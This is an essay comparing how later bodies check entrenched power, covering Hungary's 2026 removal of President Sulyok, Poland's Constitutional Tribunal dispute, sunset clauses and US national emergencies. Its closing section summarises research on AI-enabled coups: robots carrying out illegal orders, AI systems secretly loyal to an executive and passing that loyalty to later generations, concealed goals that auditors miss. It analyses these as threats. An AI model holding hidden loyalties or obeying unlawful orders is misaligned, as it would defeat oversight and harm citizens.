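- A new authority would investigate alleged financial abuses under the previous government.

According to a statement from Sulyok's office, reported in *Nem hajlandó a kormány bevárni a Velencei Bizottság állásfoglalását, nekimennek Sulyok Tamásnak* (2026) on the pro-Fidesz site Origo, the government chose an urgent procedure on 6 July without promising to wait for the Venice Commission's opinion. Parliament passed the amendment on 13 July by 139 votes to six, while Fidesz boycotted the session.

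Sulyok had five days to sign the amendment that dismissed him. Refusing would have gained him little, because Tisza had said it would impeach him if he did. Béla Pokol, a former constitutional judge, had already explained what would follow in *Hivatalos* (2026), published in the pro-Fidesz business daily Világgazdaság. A two-thirds vote to begin impeachment transfers the president's powers to the speaker of parliament. The speaker could then sign the amendment, Sulyok's term would end the next day, and the Constitutional Court would have no president left to try. Pokol called this a legal absurdity. It also shows how a two-thirds majority can remove a check without breaking any written rule. The left-leaning daily Népszava reports that Sulyok signed in the last hours before the deadline and restated his objections.

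The Venice Commission at first treated Sulyok's request as urgent and sent a delegation to Budapest on 2 July. After parliament voted, the Commission moved the case to its ordinary procedure and put it on the agenda for October. Bódog (2026) reported the change on the day of the vote in *A Velencei Bizottság mégsem sürgősséggel tárgyalja Sulyok Tamás ügyét, hanem csak októberben*. The delegation returned in October, and Fidesz gave it a written complaint. *A Velencei Bizottság vizsgálja a Tisza-kormány joggyakorlatát* (2026), on the right-wing site Gondola, summarises the complaint as saying that the amendment cut short the terms of the president and five constitutional judges. That would be a third of the court, and the amendment left the other judges in place.

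*Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart* (Sereg, 2026) reports that the commission has since postponed its opinion again, to its session of 11 and 12 December 2026, and has added questions from the Hungarian government about how to make the new constitution. Its advice on Sulyok's removal will come nearly five months after he left. The commission's opinions are not binding, but it may still influence what Tisza does next.

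The government opened work on that constitution on 4 December. Citizens can send proposals on the procedure until 15 January 2027, and parliament is to vote on the procedure in February. Fakti.bg's *Péter Magyar launches process for a new constitution of Hungary* describes a Constitutional Council of 40 members: ten from the governing party, six from opposition groups in parliament, four from parties outside it, and 20 from civil society, law faculties and legal bodies. The council would only advise, and the government would write the text. Magyar expects the work to take at least a year and intends to put the result to a referendum, which has no date yet. He also wants to stop every new two-thirds majority from rewriting the constitution as it pleases. He plans a new electoral law before the 2030 election, so Tisza may give up the rules that produced its majority.

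### Poland since 2023

The parties of Tusk's coalition won 248 of the Sejm's 460 seats in October 2023. That is enough to pass a bill, but the president can veto it, and overriding a veto takes three-fifths of the votes cast. If every member votes, an override needs 276 votes, 28 more than the coalition won, and a constitutional amendment needs 307. Law and Justice won 194 seats and can block an override alone.

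Duda stayed in office until August 2025. He declined to sign the coalition's laws on the judicial council and the Constitutional Tribunal, and sent them to the Tribunal for review. Karol Nawrocki, whom Law and Justice backed, won the 2025 presidential election and vetoed a second attempt to change how Poland chooses the council's members.

The coalition found a way around that veto. The council's four-year term ran out in May 2026, and the Sejm elected its 15 judicial members under the rules that Law and Justice had written. Assemblies of judges around the country first gave their opinions on the candidates, according to *Karol Nawrocki zawetował ustawę praworządnościową*, by the private broadcaster TVN24. The governing parties then put forward 13 of the 15 members and two opposition parties put forward one each. The rules let whichever politicians have a majority choose the council, and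 the coalition could use them without the president's signature. But the change depends on the coalition's goodwill, and a new majority can pack the council again.

It could not deal with the 3,000 judges in the same way. On 22 October 2026 the Sejm passed an act that would have cancelled the council's nominations from 2018 to May 2026. The posts would have become vacant, and new competitions would have been held to fill them. Judges promoted in those years would have returned to their earlier posts, but could have kept working in their current courts until the competitions ended. Parties to some of their cases could have asked for new proceedings, within limits, but most judgments would have stood.

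Nawrocki vetoed the act on 30 November. He said that it would divide judges into better and worse, and that an ordinary statute could not undo appointments that the constitution entrusts to the president. His objection has some force. The constitution protects judges from removal, and the act would have moved thousands of them at once, regardless of what each had done. The government answers that judges selected by an unlawful body never acquired that protection. Waldemar Żurek, the justice minister, announced a "plan B" after the veto but did not say what it was.

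The delay is also expensive for Poland. On 25 November the European Court of Human Rights resumed more than 1,600 cases about the Polish courts, as Europa Press' *El Tribunal Constitucional de Polonia suspende a su expresidente* reports. It had put such cases on hold after a 2023 judgment in a case brought by former president Lech Wałęsa, to give Poland time to remove the cause. Żurek publicly asked Nawrocki whether he wanted to expose the country to millions in losses. The court can order Poland to compensate the applicants, but it cannot pass the law that would prevent new cases.

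### The fight for the Tribunal

Tusk's government first refused to publish the Tribunal's rulings and left its vacant seats empty. It changed course after 18 December 2025, when the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Tribunal was not an independent and impartial court because of irregularities in the appointment of three judges in 2015 and its president in 2016. Żurek had said he was waiting for this ruling before putting new judges on the Tribunal, according to the Czech public broadcaster ČT24's *Polský ústavní soud není nezávislý a nestranný, uvedl Soudní dvůr EU*. No Polish government could replace the judges in Luxembourg, which gave them an advantage over Polish judges.

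Between March and September 2026 the Sejm elected eight new members to the 15-seat tribunal, a majority. Nawrocki refused to swear in five of them, including Maciej Berek, a former minister and close ally of Tusk. *What is at stake in Poland's constitutional tribunal dispute?* (Szczerbiak 2026) describes what followed. The five took their oaths in parliament, but Święczkowski would not let them sit. On 30 October one of them, Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, claimed authority as the member with the longest service as a judge, suspended Święczkowski and his deputy, Bartłomiej Sochański, for a month, and took temporary control. The new members entered the building under State Protection Service escort while police faced protesters at the gates. Nawrocki turned back on his way to Senegal and went into the building in the early hours.

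The validity of the general assembly Korwin-Piotrowska called that night depended on how many members the Tribunal had. The assembly needs two-thirds of the members, and eight came. If the Tribunal had 15 members, the assembly needed ten and was invalid. Her supporters subtracted the two suspended judges and the last remaining understudy, leaving 12, of which eight is exactly two-thirds.

Each step in this argument depends on the one before. If an oath in parliament does not count, Korwin-Piotrowska was not yet a judge of the Tribunal and could not suspend anyone. If the suspensions were void, the total was not 12 and the assembly had no quorum. A chamber of the Supreme Court annulled the suspensions, but police still kept the two men out, according to Gândul's *Bătălia pentru controlul Tribunalului Constituțional din Polonia continuă*, a Romanian report that draws on the liberal Polish daily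 Gazeta Wyborcza. The Tribunal's new leadership then lifted their immunity, allowing prosecutors to charge them with abuse of office, but refused to allow their detention. On 26 November Żurek announced that a disciplinary panel of the Tribunal had suspended Święczkowski for a further year.

Jarosław Wyrembak told Magyar Nemzet that police still guard the main entrance to Poland's Constitutional Tribunal (*Kivéreztetés és rendőrkordon a lengyel Alkotmánybíróságnál*, 2026). He also called the rule of law in Poland an illusion, but he is a party to the dispute as one of the understudy judges, and the Hungarian newspaper is allied with his side.

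### Seats, veto points and time

| | Hungary | Poland |
|---|---|---|
| Years the earlier party governed | 16 | 8 |
| Successor's seats | 141 of 199 (71%) | 248 of 460 (54%) |
| Seats needed to amend the constitution | 133 | 307, and a majority in the upper house |
| Seats needed to override the president | Simple majority | 276 |
| Who chooses the president | Parliament | Voters |
| Time in office before the main step | 65 days, to the 17th amendment | 34 months, to the takeover of the Tribunal |
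| What the successor reversed | The presidency, five constitutional judgeships on Fidesz's count, Orbán's eligibility | Control of the Tribunal, in part, and of the judicial council |
| What still stands | The 2011 constitution, as amended, and its two-thirds rules | The status of about 3,000 judges and the 2017 rules on the council |

The last two rows suggest that how deeply a system is entrenched matters less than whether the successor has the majority needed to change it. Fidesz had built its system around two-thirds majorities, so a party with two-thirds could dismantle it. With nine fewer seats, Tisza would have had 132, one short. It would still have governed, but with Sulyok in office until 2029, a Constitutional Court that Fidesz had chosen and a long list of cardinal laws it could not amend. Hungary would then look much more like Poland, and might be worse off, because the Budget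 Council could have blocked the government's spending.

The two presidents are different kinds of obstacle. The old majority put Sulyok in office. Polish voters chose Nawrocki in 2025, a year and a half after Tusk took office, knowing that he would probably obstruct the government. His vetoes protect what Law and Justice did, but he is also a simultaneous check with a more recent mandate than the Sejm's. Relying on successor bodies to restrain controllers means accepting that a second successor body may disagree with the first.

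Two countries are too few to separate the effect of seat numbers from that of their other differences. Tisza is one party with one leader, while Tusk manages a coalition. The Polish president has a stronger veto than the Hungarian president, whatever the number of seats in parliament. Hungary's new government has been in office for less than a year, which is too short to know whether its changes will last.

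A more serious limit is that both countries held competitive elections and both controllers accepted defeat. The governing parties had tilted the contest, especially through state media, but they let their opponents stand and counted the votes. The deterrence condition includes *s*, the chance that an independent reviewer exists later, and in both countries one did. If a controller cancels the election, there is no successor legislature to compare, so these cases cannot show how often later review fails because no reviewer exists.

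### Restoring the constitution or repeating the abuse

The Hungarian constitution already allowed parliament to accuse a president before the Constitutional Court, which could remove him. Supporters of the 17th amendment can reply that this procedure was itself part of the entrenchment, since Fidesz had chosen both the president and the judges who would decide his case. The procedure also requires an intentional breach of the law. Magyar's complaint was that Sulyok had done nothing to stop Orbán's antidemocratic measures. That is a serious charge against a guardian of the constitution, but his inaction was probably not an intentional breach of the law.

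Voters had also heard the promise to remove him before they gave Tisza its majority. In *Sulyok a Velencei Bizottságnál is rossz helyen keresi vélt igazát* (2026), an opinion piece for the weekly HVG, Mátyás Eörsi observes that Fidesz ignored the Venice Commission's opinions throughout its time in government. That weakens Fidesz's standing to complain but does not justify the amendment.

Sulyok argued that only the Constitutional Court may remove a president, and that dismissing him on political grounds sets a precedent for the heads of other independent institutions (Népszava, *Sulyok Tamás szerint sérti a jogállamiságot az Alaptörvény tizenhetedik módosítása*, 2026). Péter Hack, a constitutional lawyer and former liberal politician, wrote that no European country had removed a president in this way since 1950 (Magyar Nemzet, *Abszolút önkény* ["Absolute tyranny"], 2026). Criticism from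 outside the Fidesz camp carries more weight. Human Rights Watch accepts that the new government has a mandate to repair the damage and reverse the stacking of state institutions, but compares the age limit to the one Fidesz used against judges in 2011. András Baka's case is an even closer parallel, because there too a constitutional amendment ended one particular official's term.

The European Commission told members of the European Parliament that it would assess Sulyok's removal as part of Hungary's wider effort to restore the rule of law, rather than judge the amendment alone. This is reasonable if the wider effort succeeds, but it delays the judgment until it is too late to help him.

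One test for telling restoration from repetition is whether a rule will also bind the people who wrote it. The age limit will apply to every constitutional judge Tisza appoints. The eight-year limit will stop Magyar in 2034 if he is still in office. The 12-year limit on members of parliament will reach Tisza's 2026 intake in 2038, but it will affect the opposition first. Magyar Nemzet counts half of the opposition's members among those it will exclude in 2030, and none from Tisza, which is new to parliament. All three rules were convenient for Tisza when it passed them, but they are general. The provision that dismissed Sulyok applied only to him and cannot restrain anyone else.

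The drawback is that the next party with 133 seats can do the same. Officials who know this have less reason to rely on their fixed terms and more reason to please whoever is about to win, like the judges in Helmke's Argentine study. That could help against a controller who is losing power, but it would do harm under a secure one, when an official with a protected term may be the only person able to refuse him. Magyar's plan for a constitution that is harder to amend would reduce the danger, and a referendum would at least give the decision to voters rather than his own parliamentary majority. Fidesz can fairly object that he wants to restrict this power only after using it himself.

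In Poland the dispute is about who may act at all. Szczerbiak describes the government's reasoning as "transitional justice", meaning that exceptional measures are justified to repair a court that Law and Justice captured unlawfully. Rulings from Strasbourg and Luxembourg support the premise that the captured Tribunal was not a lawful court. In December 2015, before the capture, the Tribunal also ruled that a president must swear in properly elected judges without delay, so Nawrocki's refusal to do so is hard to defend. *Crisis in Poland*, a commentary from the think tank European Council on Foreign Relations, reports that four former presidents of the Tribunal called the October takeover the only viable legal way to rescue it.

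None of this proves that parliament may hear the oaths instead, or that police may keep out a judge whose suspension another court has annulled. Law and Justice maintains that its appointments were lawful, that they corrected Civic Platform's attempt to entrench itself in 2015, and that a government cannot choose which rulings to recognise. The last point is the strongest, because Law and Justice's opponents were right to call it an abuse when that party refused to publish rulings in 2016. The present government has better grounds for refusing, but a future one can claim grounds too, and Poland no longer has a court that both sides would trust to judge the claim. If Law and Justice returns to power, the members who suspended Święczkowski may face prosecution themselves, so they have reason to fear losing control of the building.

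The ECFR commentary backs the takeover but concludes that half of the country will never trust the resulting Tribunal. It proposes a "constitutional reset", in which both camps would agree on new rules and replace the whole court. Several smaller parties on both sides support the idea, but the commentary considers it unrealistic before the parliamentary election due in autumn 2027. Polls show no clear majority for that election, and Nawrocki's term runs until August 2030.

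## Rules that make a later body decide again

Tusk's coalition has struggled in Poland because what Law and Justice left behind stays in force until someone has the votes to change it. Some constitutions and statutes reverse this default, so that a power ends, or a change never takes effect, unless a later body votes for it.

The default, meaning what happens when nobody acts, affects whether an emergency power continues. Suppose two chambers and a president each have an even chance of wanting the power to continue, and their opinions are independent. The power survives seven times in eight if it continues until all three agree to end it, but only once in eight if it lapses unless all three agree to renew it. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) recounts that Elbridge Gerry objected to a tax law without an end date in the first American Congress because the president or a single chamber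 could then block its repeal.

When a power lapses automatically, later review also depends on fewer steps. Nobody has to discover what the controller did or rule against him, and the power ends even if he has dissolved the parliament that would have renewed it. But soldiers and officials still have to stop taking his orders on the day it ends.

### The Roman dictatorship

In normal years two consuls governed Rome, and each could block the other. In an emergency the Senate could ask one of them to name a dictator, who took sole command for a stated task, such as winning a war or holding an election. He had to resign when he finished the task, or after six months at the latest. Romans admired Cincinnatus, who according to legend defeated an invading army in 458 BC and stepped down after about two weeks.

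Dozens of men held the dictatorship before 202 BC, and Roman tradition records none who kept it by force. Checks that applied while they were in office helped hold them to the limit. In 363 BC Lucius Manlius, whose only task was to hammer a ritual nail into a temple wall, tried to raise an army for a war, and the tribunes made him resign. A dictator also commanded citizens who expected to go home to their farms, and he would soon be an ordinary senator again.

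By the first century BC, soldiers looked to their general for land and money. Sulla, who had just won a civil war, became dictator in 82 BC under a law that set no end date for his term. He resigned voluntarily a few years later. Caesar held the office for eleven days in 49 BC, then received it for a year, for ten years in 46 BC, and for life early in 44 BC. Conspirators killed him within weeks, and his ally Mark Antony passed a law abolishing the office.

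Both men held power beyond six months under new grants from political bodies that were in no position to refuse a man with an army. A time limit in ordinary law does not restrain a controller who dominates the body that makes ordinary law. To restrain him, the limit must be protected by a rule that one assembly cannot change alone.

### Two parliaments with an election between them

Sweden and Norway have such a rule for their constitutions. In both countries, an amendment has to wait for a newly elected parliament.

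| | Sweden | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Before the election | Parliament adopts the text by an ordinary majority | A member submits the text, and parliament does not vote on it |
| Deadline | The proposal must reach the chamber nine months before the election, unless five-sixths of those voting in the constitutional committee waive this | The text must be submitted in one of the first three yearly sessions after the previous election, and published |
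| After the election | The new parliament adopts identical wording by an ordinary majority | The new parliament adopts it by a two-thirds majority, in one of its first three yearly sessions |
| Limits on content | None | An amendment may not contradict the constitution's principles or alter its spirit |
| Early elections | Possible | Impossible |

Sweden's parliament can amend the constitution if at least 175 of its 349 members vote for the amendment both before and after an election. A minority can demand a referendum on the day of that election if a tenth of the members propose it and a third support it. Voters reject the amendment if the votes against it outnumber the votes for it and exceed half of the valid votes in the parliamentary election. In 2023 a committee of inquiry proposed requiring a two-thirds majority in the second parliamentary vote.

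Norway's rule is stricter, because the parliament that proposes the change cannot decide on it. Its parliament also serves a fixed four-year term, so a government cannot shorten the wait by calling an early election, as a Swedish government can.

These rules delay a controller who keeps winning elections, but do not stop him. Under either rule, Fidesz would have had to wait until 2014 to adopt its new constitution, and that year it won exactly the two-thirds majority that Norway requires. The rules also delay those who want to undo a controller's changes. Hungary's parliament removed Sulyok three weeks after the government published the amendment, but under the Nordic rules his term would have ended before Tisza could remove him. The rules also protect only the text of the constitution, and Law and Justice captured Poland's courts without amending the constitution.

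Norway has also used successive parliaments to overcome a veto. Under its 1814 constitution, a bill became law without the king's consent if three separately elected parliaments passed it unchanged. Parliament voted to abolish the nobility in 1815 and 1818, and the reigning king refused each time. When it passed the bill again in 1821, King Karl Johan signed it.

### Jefferson's nineteen years

Thomas Jefferson wanted every law to need the consent of later voters. In a letter to Madison in September 1789, he argued that the earth belongs to the living and that no generation may bind the next. He calculated from French mortality tables that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead within 18 years and eight months. He concluded that every constitution and every law should expire after 19 years, because most of the people who could have agreed to it would be dead by then.

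Jefferson wrote that a law with an end date is much easier to manage than one that needs a repeal. He expected the objection that each generation can repeal whatever it dislikes, and answered that this would be enough only if a majority could always get its way without obstruction. In real governments, he wrote, factions, bribery, unequal representation and constitutional checks stand in the way.

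Madison replied in February 1790 that making the constitution and all laws expire on set dates would risk leaving the country without a government, unsettle property as each date approached, and deprive the constitution of the respect that comes with age. He also thought that people tacitly agree to a law if they could repeal it but do not. Jefferson's point about obstruction weakens this argument, since people who cannot gather the votes for repeal have not tacitly agreed to the law. But Madison favoured end dates for particular laws, and won one for the tax law that Gerry had argued about.

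A sunset clause ends a law or power on a set date unless a later body renews it. Gersen and Posner (2007) argue in *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions* that rules about the timing of laws can reduce conflicts of interest between legislators and the public, and correct faults in how legislators deliberate. One such rule, the 27th Amendment to the US Constitution, delays any change in congressional pay until after the next House election.

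### What renewal is supposed to achieve

The US Constitution forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time. Gersen describes two reasons Alexander Hamilton gave for this rule in Federalist 26. Legislators would have to reconsider at least every two years whether the country needed an army, and the opposition would have a regular occasion to warn the public. Hamilton thought that an army large enough to threaten liberty could grow only in stages, so its supporters would have to hold their coalition together through repeated votes.

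Gersen finds this plausible but not obviously right. A later Congress might well repeal a law that clearly harms the public anyway. Legislators may also pass a temporary law more readily than a permanent one and then look less closely at each renewal. His own case for temporary laws is strongest for newly recognised risks, such as terrorism after 2001. Legislators then have to act while they know little and the public is frightened, but they know more by the renewal date.

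The army clause had a major effect in 1877, when the Democratic majority in the House refused to fund the army unless troops stopped supporting Republican state governments in the South. Congress adjourned without an agreement, and soldiers went unpaid from July until November. The lapse gave the House influence over how the president used troops, although its aim was to end federal protection for Black voters.

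A legislature can also choose an end date to suit itself. The Sedition Act of 1798 made it a crime to publish false and malicious attacks on the government, Congress or the president. It did not protect Vice President Jefferson, who led the opposition. The Federalist majority set the act to expire on 3 March 1801, the last day of President John Adams's term, so Jefferson could not use it against them after he won the presidency.

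Hamilton's argument works only if the renewing body can refuse. Germany's Enabling Act of March 1933, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, was due to expire on 1 April 1937. By then every party but his own was illegal, and parliament renewed the act in 1937 and 1939. In 1943 Hitler extended it himself by decree.

### The case against sunset clauses

Kysar (2011) argues in *Lasting Legislation* that sunset clauses fail to deliver their claimed benefits even in a working democracy. Congress sets its own procedural rules and no outside body enforces them, so it can evade a sunset clause whenever political pressure is strong enough. She therefore recommends a presumption in favour of laws without an end date, which Congress can still repeal. In 2008, for example, it repealed a statutory ban on HIV-positive travellers that it had enacted in 1993.

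Her main evidence comes from tax law. Under budget rules, a tax cut with an end date looks cheaper than a lasting one, so legislators add end dates that they don't expect to take effect. One official list from 1991 contains 15 expiring tax provisions, while a list from 2010 contains 251. In the 25 years to 2003, Congress let only one of its regularly renewed tax breaks expire. The credit for research spending had lasted almost three decades, usually renewed for a year at a time.

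Kysar attributes this to the interests of those involved. A company that benefits from a tax break has to lobby for it at every renewal, which pays the lobbyists and brings campaign money to legislators. One member of Congress told a staff member that he would lose all his friends if the tax breaks became permanent. Renewing an earlier Congress's temporary laws also leaves a later Congress less time for its own plans. And a temporary law can produce misleading evidence about its effects, because people rush to use a tax cut that may soon end.

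By the early 1980s, 35 states had laws requiring periodic review of their agencies, and most later abandoned these reviews as costly and of doubtful use. Colorado spent $212,000 on its reviews and saved $6,810 by abolishing three small agencies.

Eyal-Cohen (2020), in *Unintended Legislative Inertia*, argues that repeatedly extending a temporary law gives it inertia. Her case study is a subsidy that began as a local remedy for a temporary problem, then grew in scope and size until it became extremely difficult to repeal. Jones and Quandt, in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, reach a more favourable conclusion, finding that state sunset laws for agencies produce consistent gains, although the size of the gains varies. In their view, sunset laws work best when legislators believe that expiry could really happen and must actively choose to renew.

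Much of Kysar's evidence concerns tax breaks, which have organised beneficiaries and few determined opponents. A controller's emergency powers usually have organised beneficiaries too, but they also have determined opponents. Kysar makes her presumption weakest for emergencies and experiments, partly because a crisis has a clearer end. But her point that a legislature can evade its own rules applies more strongly when a controller dominates the legislature.

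### The Patriot Act, 2001 to 2020

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The act widened the government's surveillance powers, and Congress, concerned for individual rights, put a four-year limit on 16 of its provisions.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2001 | Congress sets 16 provisions to expire at the end of 2005 |
| March 2006 | After short extensions, Congress makes 14 of them permanent and gives the other two a new end date |
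| December 2009 to May 2011 | Congress extends those two, and a related power from 2004, four times |
| 1 June 2015 | All three lapse |
| 2 June 2015 | The USA Freedom Act restores them until December 2019, with new limits |
| November 2019 | Congress extends them to 15 March 2020 |
| 15 March 2020 | All three lapse again |

For most of the provisions, the end date served as a trial period before they became permanent. One of the remaining two allowed investigators to demand business records. The National Security Agency used it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, under secret court orders. The public did not know this until Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked one of the orders in 2013, so the open debates of 2009 to 2011 could not address it.

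The end date mattered after the leak because it meant that the power's supporters, rather than its critics, needed a bill to pass both chambers and get the president's signature. Some supporters wanted to renew the power unchanged but did not have the votes, and in June 2015 Congress ended the bulk collection in return for restoring the rest. A federal appeals court had helped a few weeks earlier by ruling that the law did not authorise the programme.

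The 2020 lapse was more of an accident. The House and Senate passed different renewal bills, President Trump threatened a veto, and House leaders withdrew the bill in May. As in the example of the two chambers and a president, the powers ended because three parties could not agree to keep them. Investigators could still use them in cases begun before the deadline. *After the sunset* argues more generally that temporary laws can still influence behaviour after they expire.

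### The National Emergencies Act after 1983

In 1973 a Senate committee found that four national emergencies were still in force, including one that Franklin Roosevelt had declared during the banking crisis in 1933, according to Little on History.com. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended all four and made new emergencies expire after a year.

However, the act lets the president renew an emergency by publishing a notice, so the person the time limit is meant to restrain decides whether it applies. Congress also reserved the power to end any emergency by a concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass and the president does not sign, as Diamond explains in *One Emergency After Another* (2026).

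The Supreme Court removed that check in 1983. In *INS v. Chadha*, the House had voted on its own to cancel an immigrant's permission to stay in the country. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a bill through both chambers and presenting it to the president. A concurrent resolution is not presented to the president, so in 1985 Congress replaced it with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Congress had granted the emergency powers on the understanding that it could take them back by simple majority, but it now needs two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto.

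In February 2019 Trump declared an emergency at the Mexican border to pay for a wall that Congress had declined to fund in full. Both chambers voted to end the emergency, and he vetoed the resolution. The House then tried to override the veto but got 248 votes, 38 short of two-thirds.

The act also requires both chambers to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, a requirement they have largely ignored. In March 2025 the House avoided a vote on ending the emergencies behind Trump's tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China. The act sets deadlines in calendar days for handling a resolution to end an emergency, so the majority adopted a rule that the remaining days of the session would not count as calendar days for those emergencies. Kysar describes this kind of evasion.

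Nearly 50 national emergencies are now in force. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* put the total at 48 early in 2026. The Brennan Center's running list, *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026), shows at least 45 that a president declared or renewed in the year to late June. Trump declared another in August over foreign equipment in the power grid, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Most of these emergencies provide the legal basis for sanctions that many members of Congress support against foreign governments and individuals.

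The oldest national emergency still in force dates from the Iranian hostage crisis of November 1979. George W. Bush declared another three days after the 11 September attacks. Every president since has renewed it, and in September 2026 Trump extended it for a 25th year (Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*). Julie Myers Wood, a Treasury official under Bush, wrote that nobody had decided to make the related sanctions system permanent, and that renewal continued because letting the authority lapse was unthinkable.

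The Brennan Center's list shows only one emergency that Congress ended, the one for COVID-19. President Biden signed the resolution ending it in April 2023, after he had already announced that he would end the emergency in May. A few others, such as the 2009 swine flu emergency, apparently expired because nobody renewed them. One of the Iran emergencies technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late, and the president then renewed it as usual.

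Courts have been more willing to limit what a president does with an emergency than to question whether one exists. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that Trump had imposed under emergency powers. A month later he renewed the trade emergency he had cited for the broadest of them. Diamond points out that nearly 100 statutory powers have no meaningful condition except the declaration itself, so judges have little to test.

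In *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, Somin (2026) urges Congress to start limiting these powers. According to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026), he and Joshua Braver propose short expiry periods, congressional approval and closer court review. Diamond expects Trump to veto any such bill. Changing the default would then take the same two-thirds majority that Congress has been unable to muster to end a single emergency.

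### Ackerman's rising majorities

Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, proposed a stricter rule in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). The president could act alone for a week or two. An ordinary majority in Congress could then approve the emergency for two or three months. A two-month extension would then need 60 per cent of the vote, the next two months 70 per cent, and every later extension 80 per cent. Ackerman also wanted opposition members to hold a majority on the committees overseeing the emergency, so that the people with the most reason to refuse an extension would know what the government was doing.

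This table shows how many votes a president needs to keep an emergency going under each rule if every member votes.

| Rule | Senate (100) | House (435) | Where he needs them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 act as Congress wrote it | 50 | 218 | Either chamber |
| Since 1983, using his veto | 34 | 146 | Either chamber |
| Renewal by ordinary majority | 51, or 50 and the vice president | 218 | Both chambers |
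| Ackerman, 60 per cent | 60 | 261 | Both chambers |
| Ackerman, 70 per cent | 70 | 305 | Both chambers |
| Ackerman, 80 per cent | 80 | 348 | Both chambers |

The rising threshold would restrain a president whose party controls Congress, because he would soon need the opposition's votes. It would do little to limit him right after an attack. The House passed the Patriot Act by 357 votes to 66, which would have met even the 80 per cent test. Four years later it approved the main renewal bill by 251 to 174, or 59 per cent, which would have been too few under Ackerman's scheme.

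David Cole objected that the plan would let the government detain people without grounds for suspicion, and that it relied on legislators to protect minorities, which courts were better placed to do. If an emergency falls mainly on an unpopular group, even 80 per cent of Congress may be willing to continue it. Laurence Tribe and Patrick Gudridge feared that a separate constitutional regime for emergencies would make extraordinary measures seem legitimate. The 80 per cent rule would also let 21 senators end a justified emergency or demand something unrelated in exchange for their votes.

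South Africa's 1996 constitution, which influenced Ackerman, contains a milder version. A state of emergency lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for up to three months at a time. The first extension needs a majority of the members, and each later one needs 60 per cent.

When COVID-19 arrived in March 2020, the government declared a state of disaster instead, under a 2002 statute that let a minister extend it a month at a time without a vote. The choice was defensible, since a state of disaster does not allow the government to suspend constitutional rights. But the state of disaster lasted just over two years, and the government never needed the 60 per cent vote.

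## How highly capable AI changes the position of a later reviewer

An emergency power ends on its expiry date only if soldiers and officials stop obeying orders given under it. The other later checks also depended on people who could refuse to help a controller at the time or give evidence against him afterwards. They needed reviewers who arrived before the controller had made himself safe from review, understood what he had done, and could still undo at least part of it. AI that matches or exceeds human experts could remove all of these conditions, but it could also make reviewers far more effective than any court or inquiry has been so far.

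### A controller who needs fewer people

Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could end this dependence. The systems they have in mind are far more capable than those of 2025 and would outperform the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. They could also operate robots.

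An AI workforce might openly obey one leader. In one scenario, a government facing a rival power replaces its soldiers with robots. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but never decide which comes first, so in some circumstances the robots carry out illegal orders. A head of state who wants to use them against parliament does not need the support of any officers. He could also use AI to replace civil servants who refuse or report orders, even in bodies that exist to check him, such as an electoral commission.

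AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. A company's chief executive might replace his engineers with AI systems that obey him, then order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation would pass this loyalty to the next, until the army bought weapons that would turn on the government on his order. Researchers have already trained AI models to conceal a goal until they can act on it. In 2025 such deception was crude, and building it into a prominent model took so much technical work that a company could hardly have done it in secret. This will probably change once AI does the engineering. Auditors may then miss the loyalty because their own AI is weaker than the company's, or because the company does not let them examine the model's workings and training data.

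A few people might have sole use of the most capable AI systems. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and they are unlikely to release the most powerful tools for hacking or weapons design. A chief executive or president could demand exclusive access to these on security grounds. He could use them to plan political strategy, find gaps in constitutional law or break into the army's machines, and could hide how capable they are.

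In episode 46 of Daniel Filan's podcast, AXRP, Davidson describes a military coup in Ghana after which so many parts of society refused to cooperate that the new rulers eventually handed power back. With capable enough AI, they might have replaced the people who refused. He adds that a plotter needs only part of the armed forces, because soldiers mostly want to be on the winning side and a coup succeeds once everybody expects it to. A tenth of an automated army could be enough if it served the plotter and the rest did nothing during the crisis.

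A controller who needs fewer helpers also leaves fewer witnesses. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each person the controller needs has a 20 per cent chance of refusing, like the ten officers in the earlier example, and a 10 per cent chance of testifying afterwards.

| People the controller needs | Chance that nobody refuses | Chance that at least one testifies |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Almost 0% | Almost 100% |
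| 10 | 11% | 65% |
| 2 | 64% | 19% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

If nobody testifies and no other evidence survives, the chance *d* that a reviewer discovers the act falls to zero, and so does the controller's expected penalty, however severe the law.

AI could also weaken the threat of a united revolt, which in Fearon's account is what makes rulers hold elections. Revolts work through strikes, officials who stop working and soldiers who refuse to fire. If AI does the work and the fighting, a revolt of any size may fail, which would lower *s*, the chance that an independent reviewer exists later. Davidson and his co-authors add that a government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less economic reason to care whether its citizens prosper, much as governments funded by oil often become less accountable.

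AI could also make unlawful orders harder to carry out. Human officers decide separately whether to obey, but copies of one AI model that receive the same order will tend to respond alike. If its developers have successfully trained the model to refuse unlawful orders, no copy will arrest members of parliament, which would make it more reliable than human officers have been. But every copy will make the arrests if the model has been trained to obey the president. Whoever trains the system therefore makes, perhaps years in advance, the choice that officers used to make on the night of a coup. The Forethought report recommends rules requiring AI to refuse unlawful orders, together with audits and wider access to capable systems.

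It is uncertain how soon any of this could happen. Open and hidden loyalties are dangerous mainly if armies and governments rely on AI that acts by itself. Armies will be cautious about that, although the authors expect competition between states to wear down their caution. Robots also need electricity, spare parts and factories, and until AI can run those as well, the people who run them can still refuse.

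### Review calendars and the pace of AI

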